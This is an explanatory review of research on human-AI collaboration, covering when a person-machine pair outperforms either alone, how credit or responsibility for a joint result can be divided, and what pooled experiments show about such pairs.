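A pair that wants to vary the weights can use each party's confidence to decide whom to trust on each case. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) showed in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this can fail even when both parties are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that of all the cases to which a party gives a 70% chance of yes, for example, 70% turn out to be yes. Any fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or no will in some situations be less accurate than the *worse* of the two, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party.

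The example below, with 24 patients constructed by the method of their proof, shows how this can happen. Each percentage is one party's estimate of the probability that the patient is ill.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor | Machine | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 70% | Ill |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% | Ill |
| 7 | Ill | 100% | 70% | Ill |
| 3 | Healthy | 70% | 40% | Ill |
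| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | Ill |
| 7 | Ill | 70% | 100% | Ill |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. The doctor gives 10 patients a 70% chance of being ill, and 7 of them are, as are 2 of the 5 given 40% and all 9 given 100%. If the doctor and the machine each call a patient ill when their estimate is above 50%, each classifies 19 of the 24 patients correctly. Following whichever is more confident, or averaging the two estimates, gets only 18 right because both methods call everyone ill.

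Every one of these patients who gets 40% from one party and 70% from the other is healthy. A hospital couldn't see this in either party's record alone, but by comparing the two records it could classify all 24 patients correctly. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone. It doesn't rule out learning from past cases when to trust whom, and it doesn't imply that following the more confident party usually fails.

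The one exception is that a party can safely defer to a calibrated partner that is completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and the other overrule only errors it is certain about. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the overruling party may be right less often than that in the cases where the two disagree.

The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions, deterministic rules and scores that count right answers. If the score is squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the worse party. Peng and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for questions with more than two possible answers. The rules it covers can use each party's probability for every individual case, so Campagner and colleagues understate the theorem when they describe it as concerning rules that use only overall accuracy.

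*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about delegation, in which either the person or the machine handles each case alone. The component that assigns the cases must be calibrated finely enough to identify which cases the person would handle better and which the machine would.

### Shared errors and shared evidence

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tried to calculate how much overlap in errors a pair can tolerate. They measure this overlap by the correlation between the parties' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the parties err on exactly the same cases. They assume that each party's evidence follows bell curves of equal width, as in the formula for d-prime, and consider any rule for combining the two answers that uses only those answers and the confidence behind them. They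 conclude that synergy is impossible once the correlation reaches a threshold. For two equally accurate parties who do little better than chance, the threshold is roughly their accuracy.

That formula doesn't apply to more accurate pairs. In the 100-case example, choosing between the answers stops helping when the person shares all the machine's errors, and the correlation is then only 0.67.

A sharp threshold is doubtful for equally skilled parties anyway. In the standard bell-curve model, averaging their evidence multiplies d-prime by √(2/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between their evidence. The gain shrinks as r rises but disappears only when r is 1. Two parties who are each right 80% of the time would together be right about 88% of the time with independent evidence, and about 80.6% with a correlation of 0.9.

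Guo and colleagues tested their predictions on 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that had classified the same pictures. Pairings below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which could be due to chance. These results are consistent with the gain either shrinking gradually or stopping at the threshold. Gains were also larger when one member's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than the other's did. The average gain was 5.8 points in the third of pairings where this difference was largest and 2.1 points in the third where it was smallest. An AI that is unsure when it is likely to be wrong may therefore make a better partner than a more accurate one that is always confident.

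The errors of people and machines are not usually independent, though assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared forecasts by people and by language models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but no other prompt tested made either correlation negative.

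Byun and Wilder considered a person who knows only that the AI's answers track the truth to at least some minimum degree. They proved that if the person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, the person can use the AI in a way guaranteed to reduce their own average squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, and the person's own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. The result guarantees augmentation rather than synergy, since the comparison is with the person alone.

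People also have to notice when the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who treats the AI's advice as entirely separate evidence when some of it overlaps with what the person already knows. Suppose a doctor and an AI both use the same blood test to put the chance of a disease at 80%. Multiplying their odds counts the test twice and gives 94%, but the right figure is still 80%.

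In one model of AI-assisted decisions, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold its advice until the AI improves. If the overlap is large, the best arrangement is always the person alone or the AI alone. In all three cases, a strong enough AI does better by itself, but this assumes that people never learn to use it better.

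### Dialogue, open-ended work and cost

Most of these results assume that each party gives one answer and the answers are then combined. In a conversation, the person can ask what the machine noticed, mention a symptom it didn't know about and get a different answer. Guo and colleagues exclude this kind of deliberation from their bounds. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) offers a more hopeful result for parties who hold different information about the same case. They exchange only predictions, but revise them over several rounds, and each revision reveals something about what the party making it knows. If the parties are ideal reasoners and continue until they agree, their final prediction is at least as accurate as that of the best linear formula using both parties' information. People and language models are not ideal reasoners, so the result shows only what conversation could achieve.

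The arithmetic fits open-ended work even less well. Such work has no fixed set of answers to choose between and often no agreed truth to score them against. Two people who write an essay with the same AI may produce different essays that are both good, and a draft can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next. A writer can also develop the machine's idea into something neither would have produced alone, which a count of corrected errors doesn't measure.

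Cost matters even for yes-or-no questions. Suppose that settling each of the 26 disagreements in the 100-case example takes 15 minutes and raises the score from the machine's 90 to 92. The pair has spent six and a half hours to avoid two errors. That is cheap if the errors are missed cancers and expensive if they are misfiled invoices. Ferrario and colleagues express the trade-off as

net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost

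where λ is the smallest reduction in error that an institution would accept for each unit of cost. They call synergy efficient when the net gain is positive.

They also argue that synergy shouldn't be the goal in itself. They start from a theory of knowledge in which accepting a result is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient can't check a diagnosis made by a doctor with an AI, but can ask whether that way of making diagnoses has a good record. Past synergy is evidence that it does, because it shows that the pair was more accurate than either the doctor or the AI would have been alone. But a process can be reliable without synergy, since no pair can improve on a perfect machine, and a doctor who always deferred to one would be perfectly reliable. A poor pair can also show synergy if both members are even worse alone. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want institutions to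 consider other evidence too, such as validation, staff training and monitoring after software updates.

This is a sensible role for synergy, but synergy matters less to the patient than they suggest. A patient mainly needs to know how often the pair is right, and an accuracy of 92% is equally reassuring whether the machine alone would have scored 90% or 95%.

Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic laboratory that compares recordings of robbery calls with suspects' voices. The examiner and the software are both accurate and usually agree, so working through a case together improves the result only slightly. Each extra check takes time the examiner could spend on other cases, and the examiner has to defend it under cross-examination. The laboratory can reasonably accept synergy where it takes little extra work and put its effort into peer review, proficiency tests and using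 the software only on the kind of recordings it was validated for.

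## Ways to divide a joint result between person and machine

In the 100-case example, the person alone gets 80 right and the machine alone gets 90. Suppose that together they get 92, and that guessing would get 50. The pair has synergy, but it is not obvious how much of the 92 to credit to the person and how much to the machine. Several methods give a numerical answer, but the answers differ because each method measures something different.

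### What each party adds to the other

Without the person, the score falls from 92 to 90, so the person's marginal contribution is 2 points. Without the machine, the score falls to 80, so the machine's marginal contribution is 12. A clinic deciding whether to do without one of them needs these figures.

But these figures don't divide up the whole result, because the two marginal contributions add up to only 14 points, while the pair scores 42 points above guessing. The other 28 points would remain if either the person or the machine were removed, because the one left can supply them.

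Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the whole, as with Ashby's stoker and his coal. Amin and colleagues, who modelled people double-counting evidence they share with an AI, give the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only when they are confident of the diagnosis. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has the disease, that doctors treat when the chance is above 50%, and that a positive finding by either the doctor or the AI multiplies the odds by 50. One positive finding raises the chance to about 5%, so neither party alone ever leads to treatment. Two independent findings raise it to about 71%, which is enough for treatment. Removing either party would lose the entire benefit, so each party's marginal contribution equals all of it.

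A party's marginal contribution can be small because its information could add little even if used perfectly, or because the pair uses that information badly. Amin and colleagues separate these two effects for the machine's information. Suppose the pair would get 95 cases right if it made perfect use of everything both parties know. The machine's information could then add 15 points to the person's score, but the pair loses 3 of them through imperfect use and gains only 12. Likewise, the person's knowledge could add 5 points to the machine's score but adds only 2. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) find in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at working alone, so training might recover some of that loss without making anyone better at the task alone.

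### Averaging over who joins first

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that divides the whole result among the parties. Each party's share is the number of points it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order | Person adds | Machine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person joins first | 30 | 12 |
| Machine joins first | 2 | 40 |
| Average | 16 | 26 |

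The *Shapley value* is therefore 16 points for the person and 26 for the machine, which add up to 42. We can get the same figures by giving each party its marginal contribution plus half of the 28 points that either could have supplied.

For a group of any size, party i receives

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of parties that joined before i and v is the score that a set achieves above the baseline. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the rule to teams of language models, lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

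- The shares add up to the value that the whole group creates.
- Interchangeable members get equal shares.
- A member that never changes any outcome gets nothing.
- A member's share of two tasks taken together is the sum of its shares of each.

Shares that meet these conditions can still mislead, because the Shapley value doesn't show who produced the synergy. With two parties, the gap between the shares always equals the gap between the solo scores, which is 10 points here. If the pair had scored 99 instead of 92, each share would have risen by 3.5 points, even if the person had caught all the additional errors and the machine had done nothing new.

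This method also cannot distinguish indispensable parties from redundant ones, as marginal contribution can. It gives half each to the stoker and the coal, which are both needed, and half each to Licklider's person and computer, though each would have reached the same decision alone.

The doctors in the prostate study had a negative marginal contribution, but their Shapley share is about 42% of the pair's improvement over guessing, because the Shapley calculation also counts how well they did without the machine. A large Shapley share is therefore not a reason to keep someone in the loop.

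### Where to start counting, and whom to count

The shares also depend on the baseline. If we count from 0 instead of from the 50 points that guessing earns, the person gets 41 points and the machine 51. Whoever joins first is then also credited with the 50 points for guessing, and since each party joins first in half of the orders, each gains 25. The person's share of the total rises from 38% to 45% with no change in either party's performance.

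A baseline of 0 makes sense if the cases would otherwise go unanswered, or 50 if someone could toss a coin. A baseline of 70 may suit a clinic better if 70 of the 100 patients are healthy, because calling everyone healthy would score 70 without any examinations. From that baseline, the person gets 6 points and the machine 16, so the person's share falls to 27%.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value to divide responsibility for bad outcomes, so they measure responsibility from the lowest risk the parties could have achieved together. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. If both had braked, both would have failed to stop 12%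 of the time, so the snow accounts for 12 percentage points of the risk and the cars for the other 88.

The rule assigns 64 of those points to the first car and 24 to the second. Both cars did the same thing, but a different action by the first would have been more likely to prevent the crash. The arithmetic would be the same if a person were driving one of them, although courts also divide fault on other grounds.

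The division also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose we add the machine's developers to the original example because the machine can do nothing without them. The person's share rises from 16 points to 20.7, and the machine and the developers get 10.7 each. The person gains nearly 5 points only because we listed the developers separately, though their work was already part of the result. If we also accepted Ashby's argument that a learning machine's environment is part of its designer, the list of parties would grow further.

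### How far the machine's output settles the action

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted to measure a person's causal responsibility, the difference the person makes to what a system does. An existing measure gives each party a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that party's action decisive. The stoker scores 1 because the factory already depends on him, and Licklider's computer user scores ½ because the computer's answer would have to change before the user's action became decisive. But this measure applies to one known event, and designers need to know how much an operator will contribute on average over many future events.

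Douer and Meyer built instead on Roger Conant's analysis of how information flows between the parts of a system. Let Y be the machine's output and X the person's action. If the person's action determines the outcome, then

human share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Here H is entropy, so H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the machine's output, and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about both together. The share is 0 if the machine's output settles the action completely, and 1 if the action is independent of it. (Their 2019 paper, described below, misprints the numerator as H(X, Y) − H(X).)

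Suppose a machine labels half of all scans "cancer" and half "clear", and a doctor follows each label 90% of the time. The doctor's verdict has 1 bit of uncertainty before the label is known and 0.47 bits after, so the doctor's share is 0.47. The share is high even though the doctor departs from the machine in only one case out of ten, because entropy measures how hard the verdicts are to predict, and occasional departures make every verdict a little uncertain. If the doctor follows the machine 99% of the time, the share falls to 0.08.

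Douer and Meyer then calculated the share for an ideal operator who knows how good the machine is, has separate evidence and has the same priorities as the machine's designers. Their main example was a weapon that finds and classifies targets. If the machine's d-prime is more than double the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%. If the two are equally good, the operator's share is roughly 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because the operator has little reason to change an answer based on a poor machine's output.

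The operator's share is the same whether they must approve each attack or can only cancel it, because the information flows in the same way. But the model does not account for time, and an operator with two seconds to cancel an attack may have no practical influence.

### Sixty students and a coloured square

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of mostly short rectangles, representing intact items, or a group of mostly long ones, representing defective items. A small square turned red or green to show a machine's classification. Students gained a point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

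For half the students, the groups overlapped so much that the best anyone could do by eye was a d-prime of 1. For the other half, the limit was 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak machine (d-prime of 1, right 69% of the time) and a strong one (d-prime of 2.3, right 87% of the time). They did 100 trials with each machine, the first 50 for practice.

| Person's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Best possible joint d′ | Measured joint d′ |
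|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model was least accurate when a weak person worked with a strong machine. It predicted a human share of 12%, but the students' share was 46%. Their joint sensitivity was 2.0, below the machine's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square every time, which would have made the human share zero. Douer and Meyer attribute the gap between the predicted and actual shares to students overestimating their own ability.

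The joint sensitivity was also lower than the better member's when a strong person worked with a weak machine, but higher when the two were equally good. This comparison is less certain for the people than for the machines, because the students never worked unaided. Their figures of 1 and 2.3 are limits set by the rectangles, which a real person working alone might not have reached.

A second experiment, with 30 new students, repeated the weak-person, strong-machine condition and found that the person's share was 43%. The same students also used a machine that was just as sensitive but had a much lower threshold for calling items defective. It caught 99.6% of the defects and wrongly flagged 65% of the intact items. The model predicted that people would rely less on a machine with such a different threshold, giving them a share of 73%, and the measured share was 85%.

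Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. This shows that the two sets of figures rise and fall together, but individual predictions can still be far off, such as 12% where the true share is 46%. The model is therefore good at ranking these arrangements by how much people influence them, but poor at estimating the influence of someone who works with a much better machine. The question matters most in that arrangement, since the person may be there only because a rule requires it.

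Students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured shares, but depended more on how good the students thought the machine was than on how much they had influenced the results.

### Influence without skill

The measure captures a person's influence on the results, not the quality of those results. This answers the obvious objection that a person who chooses at random scores 100%. If a doctor tosses a coin for every scan, the verdicts are independent of the machine's labels, so knowing the labels doesn't help predict them. But the doctor still determines who gets treated, and a hospital investigating the harm would be right to look at the doctor rather than the software. The students who overruled the strong machine also increased their share by making the results worse.

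This reply is sound, but the measure doesn't capture influence exactly either. In the 100-case example, a person who never sees the machine's output still agrees with it in 74 cases if their errors are independent. When yes and no are equally common, the formula gives this person a share of 83%, although the machine had no influence on them. The formula treats agreement as if the machine had caused it, when both may have recognised the same cancers. To measure the machine's influence, an experimenter would have to change its output on the same cases and see whether people's answers change.

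Someone who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends gets a share of 0, because the machine's output predicts the action perfectly. If someone approves every application, the share is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added separate scores for the human's influence on a single past decision and the quality of that decision. In their example, an alarm system reports a threat. The chance of a threat is 72% based on the alarm alone and 1% based on the operator's own evidence alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so the operator ignores the alarm. Because the combined estimate is much closer to the operator's figure than to the alarm's, the operator's share of the information behind the decision is 79%. The decision scores 100% for reasonableness, even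 though the threat was real, because ignoring the alarm was clearly the better choice given the available evidence.

Separating the two scores is an improvement because it lets an investigator conclude that the operator caused the bad outcome but decided well. The reasonableness score has a technical flaw, though. It depends on the units used, because it compares the expected benefits of the possible actions through an exponential function. In one near-tie, the slightly worse action scores 78%. That action would score almost zero if the same costs and benefits were counted in units a hundred times smaller, as in switching from dollars to cents.

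### Scoring the human part of a text

A piece of writing has no count of right answers to divide. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, divide its information instead. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment, given the text before it, and the less probable the text, the greater its *surprisal*. They calculate the surprisal of the finished text twice, once without the person's prompt and once with it:

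human contribution = 1 − (surprisal with the prompt / surprisal without it)

If a text has 100 units of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, the prompt accounts for 60% of the information and the person gets a score of 0.6. Someone who wrote a detailed outline should therefore score higher than someone who typed only a title.

Xie and colleagues tested the score on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. The model received a complete draft to polish, a summary to expand, only a title, or only a subject (not used for poems). The score fell in that order, as it should. Human judges also compared 1,500 pairs of texts, along with their inputs, and agreed with the scores about 96% of the time. But the researchers chose only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so the judges saw few pairs that were hard to tell apart.

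The test also can't show whether the score measures information or the person's ideas, because a full draft contains more of both than a title does. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) separated the two by asking models to write news articles from a title and copy eight meaningless codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", into the text. With one model, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75. In a smaller comparison, a title with eight random codes scored higher than a summary of the article's main ideas.

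They then kept each text fixed and changed only the prompt given to the scoring model. For one set of articles, the average score was 0.85 when the prompt included the codes and 0.15 when it didn't. A company with the full record would call those articles mostly human, while a teacher who saw only the title request would call them mostly machine-made.

The cause is that the score is an average weighted by surprisal. Suppose an article has 400 units of surprisal and a score of 0.40, and someone adds codes with 100 units and a score of 0.95. The new score is

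0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The codes make up a tiny part of the text but a fifth of its surprisal, so measuring by surprisal may give a central argument in ordinary words less weight than a serial number.

Xie and colleagues also proposed a version for texts whose prompt is unknown. It estimates the minimum a person must have contributed, assuming that a model would not produce very surprising text by itself. Adding the codes raised this estimate from 0.36 to 0.68.

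A teacher would probably notice random codes. But names, quotations and technical terms are also hard to guess and easy to copy, and a filter that ignored them would also discard real contributions, such as a scientist's measurements. In a laboratory protocol, the codes themselves might be what the person contributed.

No improvement in scoring can reveal who wrote the prompt. Suppose a prompt would earn its author 80% of the credit, but the user may have pasted it from another chatbot and so deserve none. Anyone who sees only the prompt and the text must give the same estimate in both cases, and will be off by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. Amin, Lu and Yin accept that estimates could still be accurate on average where people's working habits are known. For a claim about one person's essay, they recommend evidence of how the person wrote it, such as saved drafts and authenticated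 logs. That seems right, particularly when a false accusation could end someone's studies.

### Why some mathematicians would rather not give a percentage

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, consider whether papers in their field, information theory, should state what percentage of a result came from AI. They think such a figure is unnecessary and extremely hard to calculate. Measuring time spent, length of text, number of proof steps, originality or importance would give different percentages, and some of these measures are matters of opinion. Contributions also depend on each other. For example, a person may reduce a problem to a simpler one, which lets an AI prove a *lemma* (an intermediate result) that the person then uses to finish the proof.

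The Shapley value doesn't help here because it doesn't account for how hard each contribution was. If a theorem needs both the person's reduction and the AI's lemma, neither is worth anything without the other, so the rule gives each party half. The split is the same whether the lemma took the AI a minute or nobody had been able to prove it for 30 years.

Tian and Narayanan recommend describing what people and AI each did at four stages: formulating the problem, finding the solution, checking it, and explaining it to readers. Where possible, authors should identify the parts that AI supplied and give prominence to even a short lemma if it resolved the main difficulty. They should also report who produced an argument separately from who verified it, because a lemma produced by AI is still the AI's contribution after a person has checked it.

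They applied this scheme to 24 recent results. People had formulated the problem in every case, but the division of work in the later stages varied widely. In one paper, by Mahdavifar and Beirami, AI systems produced the proof of the main theorem while the authors gave general direction and feedback. For a second result, which extends the theorem, the authors chose the constructions and the questions to compute and interpreted the evidence, so a single percentage for the paper would describe neither result. The 24 results are a selection, and their classification rests mostly on what authors chose to disclose. Tian and Narayanan suspect that some authors might not admit that an AI had proposed their problem.

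Their argument is strongest against percentages given without an explanation of what they measure. It is reasonable to ask for that explanation from companies that report how much of their work AI leads. The argument doesn't count against the statement that a machine adds 12 correct answers in 100 to a particular person's score. Sometimes people need a percentage for practical reasons, such as sharing prize money. They can agree on one by deciding what is fair, but it won't measure who did what.

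Descriptions can also include facts that a percentage would leave out. In one of the 24 cases, Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to calculate to within a hundredth of a bit how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes some of the bits sent. He posed the question and steered the work, while the agents developed the arguments, reviewed one another's proofs and drafted the paper. He also wrote that he did not fully understand the proof.

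## Experiments comparing the person, the machine and the pair

All the formulas for synergy and credit require measurements of how well the person, the machine and the pair do the same task. Hundreds of experiments have measured at least two of the three. The largest collection, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026), pooled 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by g = 0.53, so the average aided person did better than about 70% of the unaided ones. But pairs did worse than the better of their two members by g = 0.35.

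The estimate of the gain over people alone comes from 451 experiments, but the estimate of the shortfall comes from only 54, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. Those 54 may be unusual, since researchers have more reason to test the AI alone when they expect it to perform about as well as people or better.

### How the pooled analysis works

A peer-reviewed experiment reported in English qualified if it compared the performance of people working alone with that of people using generative AI and gave enough statistics to calculate g. AI agents did nearly all the searching and reading. They started from 1,759 records and followed citations in both directions from every paper they accepted, which produced 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading the papers.

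Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, made these decisions and extracted the numbers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. With a sample of only 30, however, as many as one paper in ten could still contain such errors. The researchers' own checks were equally small, and neither check could find eligible papers that the citation search had missed.

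Results varied widely between experiments. I², the share of this variation that reflects real differences rather than sampling error, is 93% for the gain over people alone and 94% for the shortfall. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor guide to how any particular pair will do. That average also depends heavily on a few experiments, since leaving out eight outliers reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The gain over people alone may be overestimated. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, perhaps because some small experiments with disappointing results were never published.

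*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with AI that wasn't generative. Every experiment reported scores for the person, the machine and the pair. Pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than the better of the person or machine alone. The two collections share almost no studies, so the shortfall isn't limited to one kind of AI. It looks larger in the newer collection, but chance could easily explain the difference.

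### Which pairs did better

In the 2024 collection, the pair's result depended strongly on whether the person or the machine was better alone. Where the person was better, pairs beat the person by 0.46, and where the machine was better, they fell short of the machine by 0.54. One research team tested both situations with the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. At classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

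Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but the arithmetic of the 100-case example could produce the same pattern even if everyone were equally good at judging this.

The kind of task mattered too. Pairs fell 0.27 short when they chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Creative work may be easier to share because it often combines an idea with much routine filling-in.

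In more than 95% of the 2024 systems, the machine gave its input and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. In the 2026 collection, pairs that divided the work did better against both baselines (p = 0.031 against the better party). But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests. If ten unrelated features made no difference, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one reached p < 0.05.

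In the 2024 collection, explaining the AI's answer made no clear difference, but in the 2026 collection it was associated with larger gains over people alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 2024 papers, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with synergy when participants also found out whether their answers were right, and with a shortfall when they didn't. Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Because the reanalysis compares different experiments, confirming the role of feedback would require an experiment that varies it.

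### A baseline chosen with hindsight

Both pooled analyses use the same scores to choose the better party and to compare that party with the pair, which biases the result against the pair. Suppose that a person and a machine are equally good, and that each experiment measures them with some error. The higher of their two scores will usually overstate their true ability. If each mean score has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, as it would with 25 participants, the higher one will be too high by about 0.11 on average. A pair as good as both its members would then appear worse by about g = 0.11.

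Luck can't account for the whole pattern, though. It counts against the pair whichever member is ahead, so it can't explain why pairs gained where the person was better. The shortfall of 0.54 where the machine was better is several times larger than luck would normally produce. Researchers could remove the bias by choosing the better member on half of the data and measuring that member's performance on the other half.

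Comparing pairs with the better party also relies on hindsight in a way that better statistics wouldn't fix. Suppose a firm has two tasks. People score 80 and the machine 70 on one, the scores are reversed on the other, and pairs score 78 on both. The pairs fall 2 points short of the better party each time. But if the firm doesn't know who is better at which task, giving both tasks to people or both to the machine would average 75, so the pair is the best choice until someone has tested both parties alone. The shortfall of 0.35 is therefore most useful to someone who already has those test results.

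### Conversation with two older models

Riedl and Weidmann reached a more encouraging conclusion in November 2026. They reanalysed ChatBench, a public dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, earning 10 cents for each right answer. The chatbot, assigned at random, was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models were old by late 2026.

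Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. People who did a second round alone got slightly worse, so practice doesn't explain these gains.

Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are measured against the person alone, which makes them augmentation. The pairs also outscored their better member. People with Llama scored 16 points higher than people alone, and people with GPT-4o scored 8 or 9 points higher than GPT-4o alone. The person's marginal contribution was about 33 points with Llama but only 8 or 9 with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure may overstate the pair's advantage, because a model can write out its reasoning in a chat and may do better that way than in a multiple-choice test.

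To find out whether working with AI is a separate skill, Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities:

Pr(right alone) = logistic(θ − β)

Pr(right with AI) = logistic(κ − β − γ)

Here θ is the person's ability alone, κ is their ability with AI, β is the question's difficulty and γ is the change in difficulty when AI is available. The logistic function turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%.

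This model was clearly better than one with a single ability per person at predicting answers it had not been fitted to. The correlation between people's ability when working alone and their ability with AI was 0.34, so the first accounted for about 12% of the variance in the second. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64, which raises that share to 41%. The two skills therefore overlap but are not the same. Three answers are too few to rank any individual, and the study's claims concern only the group as a whole.

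AI also narrowed the gap between strong and weak participants, reducing the variance in ability by 59%. Part of this reduction is a ceiling effect, because strong participants had less room to improve.

People who worked well with AI tended to write prompts that took account of what information the AI had and what it still needed. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate the prompts for signs of this. Higher ratings were associated with better results when people worked with AI, but not when they worked alone. The main rating scale also gave credit for saying "hello" and "thanks", but the pattern held on a narrower scale that didn't. Riedl and Weidmann do not claim that this perspective-taking caused the better results.

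### When the machine is wrong

To check whether people gained only by copying the chatbot, Riedl and Weidmann looked at questions the AI could not solve alone. People still did better on these questions with AI than without it. Their estimates imply that someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly alone would have about a 69% chance with AI on these questions and about an 80% chance on the others.

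However, "could not solve" here means that the AI was right at most half the time when tested alone. An AI that is right in 40% of attempts will often give its partner the right answer, so copying could still explain some of the gain.

A more convincing test used people who had answered each question before consulting the AI, and looked at cases where only one of the two was right. Someone who keeps their own answer 60% of the time, whoever is right, will keep 60% of their right answers and accept 40% of the AI's right answers. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who chooses without regard to who is right. In the test they added up to 147%, so people had some ability to tell which answer was right.

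Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which 1,338 people saw an AI's answer but could not ask it anything, and another 283 worked alone. The tasks were to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, and to answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The last two columns compare the two groups.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
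|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| LSAT questions | 58.2% | 65% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

The pairs beat both the person alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, so one-way advice produced synergy too. But the AI was wrong on 23 of the 120 questions, and on every one of them people did worse with its advice than without it. If people had followed the AI only when it was right, they would have scored about 97%, 98% and 86%. Their actual gain over the better of the two alone was between 21% and 38% of what those scores would have given. The LSAT result might not hold for other questions, because that test had only 20.

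Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast with ChatBench as evidence that conversation offers something one-way advice doesn't. But the comparison is uneven, because Bansal's AI gave a fixed wrong answer to each of the 23 questions, while the ChatBench questions that the AI "could not solve" include some it often got right. A fair comparison would use conversations in which the AI gave a wrong answer, and wrong advice seems to do harm in those too. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that when the AI was wrong, 10% of answers changed from right to wrong with GPT-4o and 13% with Llama.

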